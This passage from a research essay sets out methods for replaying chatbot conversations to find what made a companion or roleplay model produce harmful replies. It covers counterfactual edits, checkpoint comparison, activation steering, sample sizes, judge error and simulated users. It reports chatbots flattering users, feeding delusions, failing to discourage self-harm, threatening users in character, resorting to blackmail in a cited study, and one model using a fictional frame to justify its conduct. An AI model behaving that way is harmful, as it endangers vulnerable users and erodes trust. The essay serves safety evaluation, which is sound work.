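If the harmful line was very rare, even thousands of replies may not contain another one like it. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can then calculate how likely the recorded line was, token by token:

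log P(line | context) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | context, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

If removing one sentence from the definition makes the line a thousand times less likely, that sentence mattered, however rare the line was. But this method covers only one exact wording, and the model might have become just as likely to make the same threat in other words.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows how the rate of harmful replies should change if each cause is the main one. Holding the persona steady means keeping the model's activations close to where they were while the character still behaved as intended, for example with a version of activation capping.

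| Main cause | Remove the character definition | Cut the early turns | Add neutral turns | Swap the model or training checkpoint | Hold the persona steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the definition | Falls sharply | Little change | Little change, or falls as the instruction loses influence | Stays high in most models that follow instructions | Little change if the definition calls for the behaviour |
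| Training text | Stays high if the scene alone suggests a dark story | Falls if those turns suggested the genre | Falls if they make the story seem cosier | Already high after pretraining; varies with the training text | Uncertain |
| Reward for approval or engagement | Stays high if the habit has spread beyond certain characters | Little change | Little change | Low before training with the reward, higher afterwards | Little change if the reward altered every persona |
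| Conversation length | Little change, or rises if the definition kept the character gentle | Falls | Rises | Varies; some models drift more than others | Falls only if length acts through the persona |
| Persona shift | Falls if the definition caused the shift | Falls if those turns caused the shift | Falls if they bring the model back to its usual persona | Lower in models with a more stable persona | Falls |

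If the instruction was in the company's system prompt instead, deleting the character definition would change little, and the investigator would have to remove the instruction from the system prompt.

Adding neutral turns is especially useful because the effect should depend on the cause. If length itself is the problem, 50 turns about soup should make a threat more likely, but if the model is continuing an earlier quarrel, they should make it less likely or have no effect.

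Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, is the best way to separate the effects of training text from those of rewards. If the copy from just before reward training makes the threat as often as the final model, the reward didn't create the problem. If the final model makes it much more often, something in that stage probably did, but not necessarily the reward, because a company may have changed several things during the same stage.

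If harm falls when the persona is held steady, that is weaker evidence, for the same reason as with activation capping. The method may also work differently late in a chat. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that an adjustment to a model's activations had roughly the expected effect with an empty context but the opposite effect after a long conversation about chakras. Its effects were more consistent after a conversation about consciousness. Researchers should therefore check that the adjustment still works at the turn where the harm occurred.

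How the investigator produces the new text can also affect the result. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether changing sentences in models' reasoning altered how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect, and the models often ignored them. Sentences that the same model had generated in that context had much larger effects. If the same is true of roleplay, an investigator who writes a gentle line for Tomas by hand might wrongly conclude that Tomas's earlier tone didn't matter. It would be better to generate many replies with the original model and use a gentle one.

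### The replay studies so far

Few replay studies exist, and none of those below starts with a roleplay in which the chatbot introduced harmful content unprompted. The most relevant, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses the same donated logs as the earlier studies of delusions. It draws on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people, each stretch up to 20 messages long. At every user message, another model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. Each prompt used only the original conversation, so an unusually good or bad reply couldn't affect later ones.

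The share of replies with each kind of behaviour fell when the researchers changed the model, but part of the fall occurred without a change of model:

| Behaviour | Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship-building, such as declaring affection | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
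| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Moore and colleagues expected the first fall because they had chosen passages that contained these behaviours. The original chats may also have included system prompts or memories that the replay lacked, and some came from other models or other versions of GPT-4o. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the second column, and by that measure changing the model reduced delusional content by about 35 percentage points, not 71.

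Newer or larger models weren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, produced delusional content in 64.1 per cent of replies, compared with 56.0 per cent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Training clearly matters, but comparing finished products can't show which part of it caused the differences.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent with the added messages. This is strong evidence that the history affects the reply, but the messages came from people in the middle of a delusion, so the rise could be due to their content rather than their number. Conversations long enough to supply 350 earlier messages may also differ from short ones in other ways.

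The researchers partly addressed this with a statistical model that accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. An extra 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about 6 points in relationship-building and 4 points in delusional content. The effects on sycophancy and facilitating harm were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The statistical model didn't account for what the users had written, and that could explain the remaining rises. Adding 350 messages about recipes would better test the effect of length.

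Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. In DelusionEval, one large Qwen model often used this reasoning to justify its behaviour as creative writing or roleplay. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story. This fits the idea that a fictional frame weakens a model's safeguards, though the written reasoning may not have determined the reply.

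The published version of SIM-VAIL also includes an experiment close to replay. According to the University of Oxford, replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the effect lasted for the next five turns. A chatbot's earlier reply can therefore make later ones worse, as the precedent explanation predicts. The result doesn't explain why the first concerning reply occurred.

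*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of an AI coach for a board game, rewrote one real user message at a time while keeping the rest of the conversation and the board position the same. For example, it turned a request for the solution into a question about a possible move. The effects on the coach's reply were similar in four models from three companies. The same method could test a suspected cue in a roleplay. An investigator would change "I'll just check on the car" to "I'll just check on the soup" and count how often Tomas bolts the door.

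### How many replies to sample

The number of replies an investigator needs depends on how rare the harm is and how large a difference they want to detect. For two conditions with rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of replies for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which means that if the change makes no difference, the test will wrongly detect one 5 per cent of the time. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent:

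n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

The investigator therefore needs about 765 replies in each condition. Telling a rate of 20 per cent from 40 per cent would take about 80 per condition, but telling one in 10,000 from three in 10,000 would take roughly 78,500. Replay is much more practical once somebody has found a context in which harmful replies are fairly common.

These figures come from 765 repeated replies in one unusual conversation, so they can show what caused harm there but not whether the same cause matters in others. DelusionEval instead took a single reply at each point in hundreds of conversations. That is useful for estimating an average across those conversations, but a single reply gives little information about the risk at any one point. A good study would generate many replies in each of many conversations.

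Testing several changes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If five changes have no effect and each is tested separately at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 23 per cent. Repeating any positive test with fresh replies would catch most of these errors.

### When causes combine

Testing one change at a time can mislead if two causes work together. Suppose the user quarrelled with Tomas earlier, and Tomas's definition says that he never forgives a departing guest. With both the quarrel and the definition in the context, 20 per cent of replies contain a threat. The rate falls to 2 per cent when either one is removed, and to 1 per cent when both are.

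Removing the definition prevents 90 per cent of the threats, and so does removing the quarrel. Most of the threats occur only when both are present, so it makes no sense to attribute 90 per cent of them to each cause separately.

Removing one cause at a time can also miss causes that matter. If either the definition or the quarrel were enough to produce threats by itself, removing just one might reduce the rate only from 20 to 19 per cent. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered, because the rate would fall substantially only when both were removed.

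The remedy is to test the combinations. Five changes, each made or left out, give 32 combinations, which require about 24,500 replies at 765 per combination. A company could generate that many fairly easily, but outsiders with a small budget might test only the pairs they suspect.

Some combinations of causes involve both training and context. Rewarding intensity during training might make a model more threatening only when it plays a brooding character. Either rewriting the character or retraining the model would then stop the threats. The replay would correctly identify the character definition as a cause, even though the same definition might be harmless with another model.

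### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody wants to read 24,500 replies, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Its mistakes matter most when harm is rare. If the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the rate it reports is:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies. True threat rates of 1 and 3 per cent would then be measured as 2.9 and 4.6 per cent. The threefold difference shrinks to about 1.6-fold, and detecting it takes about 1,830 replies per condition instead of 765.

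Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In the Replika test, the judge agreed with human labels for 86.8 per cent of the replies researchers checked. But if about 15 per cent of replies were harmful, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, and check more of the flagged replies by hand.

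To tell who raised a subject first, the judge also needs to see the whole context, including the parts hidden from the user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge whether each reply made a user's situation better or worse. The researchers gave the model a description of the scenario but deliberately withheld the earlier messages. That kept the judgements independent, but a judge without those messages can't tell who introduced a subject.

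Human labels are an uncertain standard too. Kirgis and colleagues' two research assistants agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, and each agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. The main results were the same whoever did the grading. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that experts rarely agree on which chatbot responses are safe. They might agree more easily on whether a reply contains a threat and whether anyone had mentioned violence before it.

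A reply can also be helpful and harmful at once. Axios' *Study* reports Transluce's finding that a chatbot may write the suicide-related fiction a user asked for and also advise them to seek support. A single label for the whole reply would hide either the help or the harm.

If a judge makes the same mistakes in every condition, the comparison will usually still show which condition produces more harmful content. It can mislead when the judge's mistakes depend on the change being tested. For example, a judge may spot a plain threat more easily than one in theatrical prose, so removing the character might appear to increase threats only because it made them more obvious. The judge shouldn't know which condition a reply came from, but the reply's style may reveal it.

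### Simulated users who lead the conversation

Simulated users can distort a test because they are set up to complete a task. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases and wrote the user's messages to follow the stages of a worsening illness, up to an acute crisis. Across more than 157,000 turns with four models, the judge found that 37 per cent of the replies it classified made matters worse. But the messages were written in advance, so the simulated user kept getting worse even after good advice, when a real person might have calmed down or left.

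A simulated user that adapts to each reply can still push the chatbot too hard. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people's questionnaire answers. The simulated patients varied less than the real ones and had more severe symptoms than their instructions called for. They also spread their symptoms more widely than real people with the same total score. Larger models and different prompts didn't remove the problem.

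In a test of whether a chatbot introduces harmful content on its own, such exaggeration would accidentally supply cues for it. A simulated user meant to be slightly lonely might sound desperate, and a dark reply would then look less surprising than it would after a real user's message. The lack of variety also means that an unusual combination of remarks that triggers harmful content from one character might never come up.

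OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make its simulated users more realistic by supplying anonymised patterns from real chats. Companion apps could do the same. People's messages to romantic or fictional characters probably differ a good deal from their requests to ChatGPT. Researchers should also read the simulated user's messages before every harmful reply, to check that the user followed the instruction to avoid the subject.

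### Models that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can run only some of these tests on a companion app. They can talk to it, and on Character.AI they can write a character's definition and change one line at a time. They can't remove the company's system prompt, load an earlier checkpoint or adjust the model's activations. One team had to automate a web browser to test Replika because most companion apps have no API.

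Even when a chatbot has an API, the model may behave differently there than in the consumer app. Transluce, which had special access from three developers, found that recent models were generally no safer in the apps than through the API, apart from notices about sources of help. Kirgis and colleagues found otherwise for GPT-4o, but the two studies used different models and methods. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API service twice, two months apart, and got opposite results, so a model's name is not enough to identify what a researcher tested.

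The problem is worse for older cases. Transluce could test GPT-4o and other models of its generation only through the API, because they were no longer available in the apps where most people had used them. Replaying the Gavalas conversation would require the version of Gemini that was running in autumn 2025, its system prompt and any saved memories. A newer Gemini might respond well to every message in those 2,000 pages, but that wouldn't explain what happened to him.

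Researchers can use open-weight models as substitutes for a closed product, since they can change every part of the context and adjust the activations. If several of these models start threatening users when a quarrel precedes the same character definition, it becomes more plausible that quarrels lead to threats in the closed product too. Testing the product itself still requires the old model and its settings, so anyone who buys only Character.AI's chat histories can read what its characters wrote but can't rerun the conversations.
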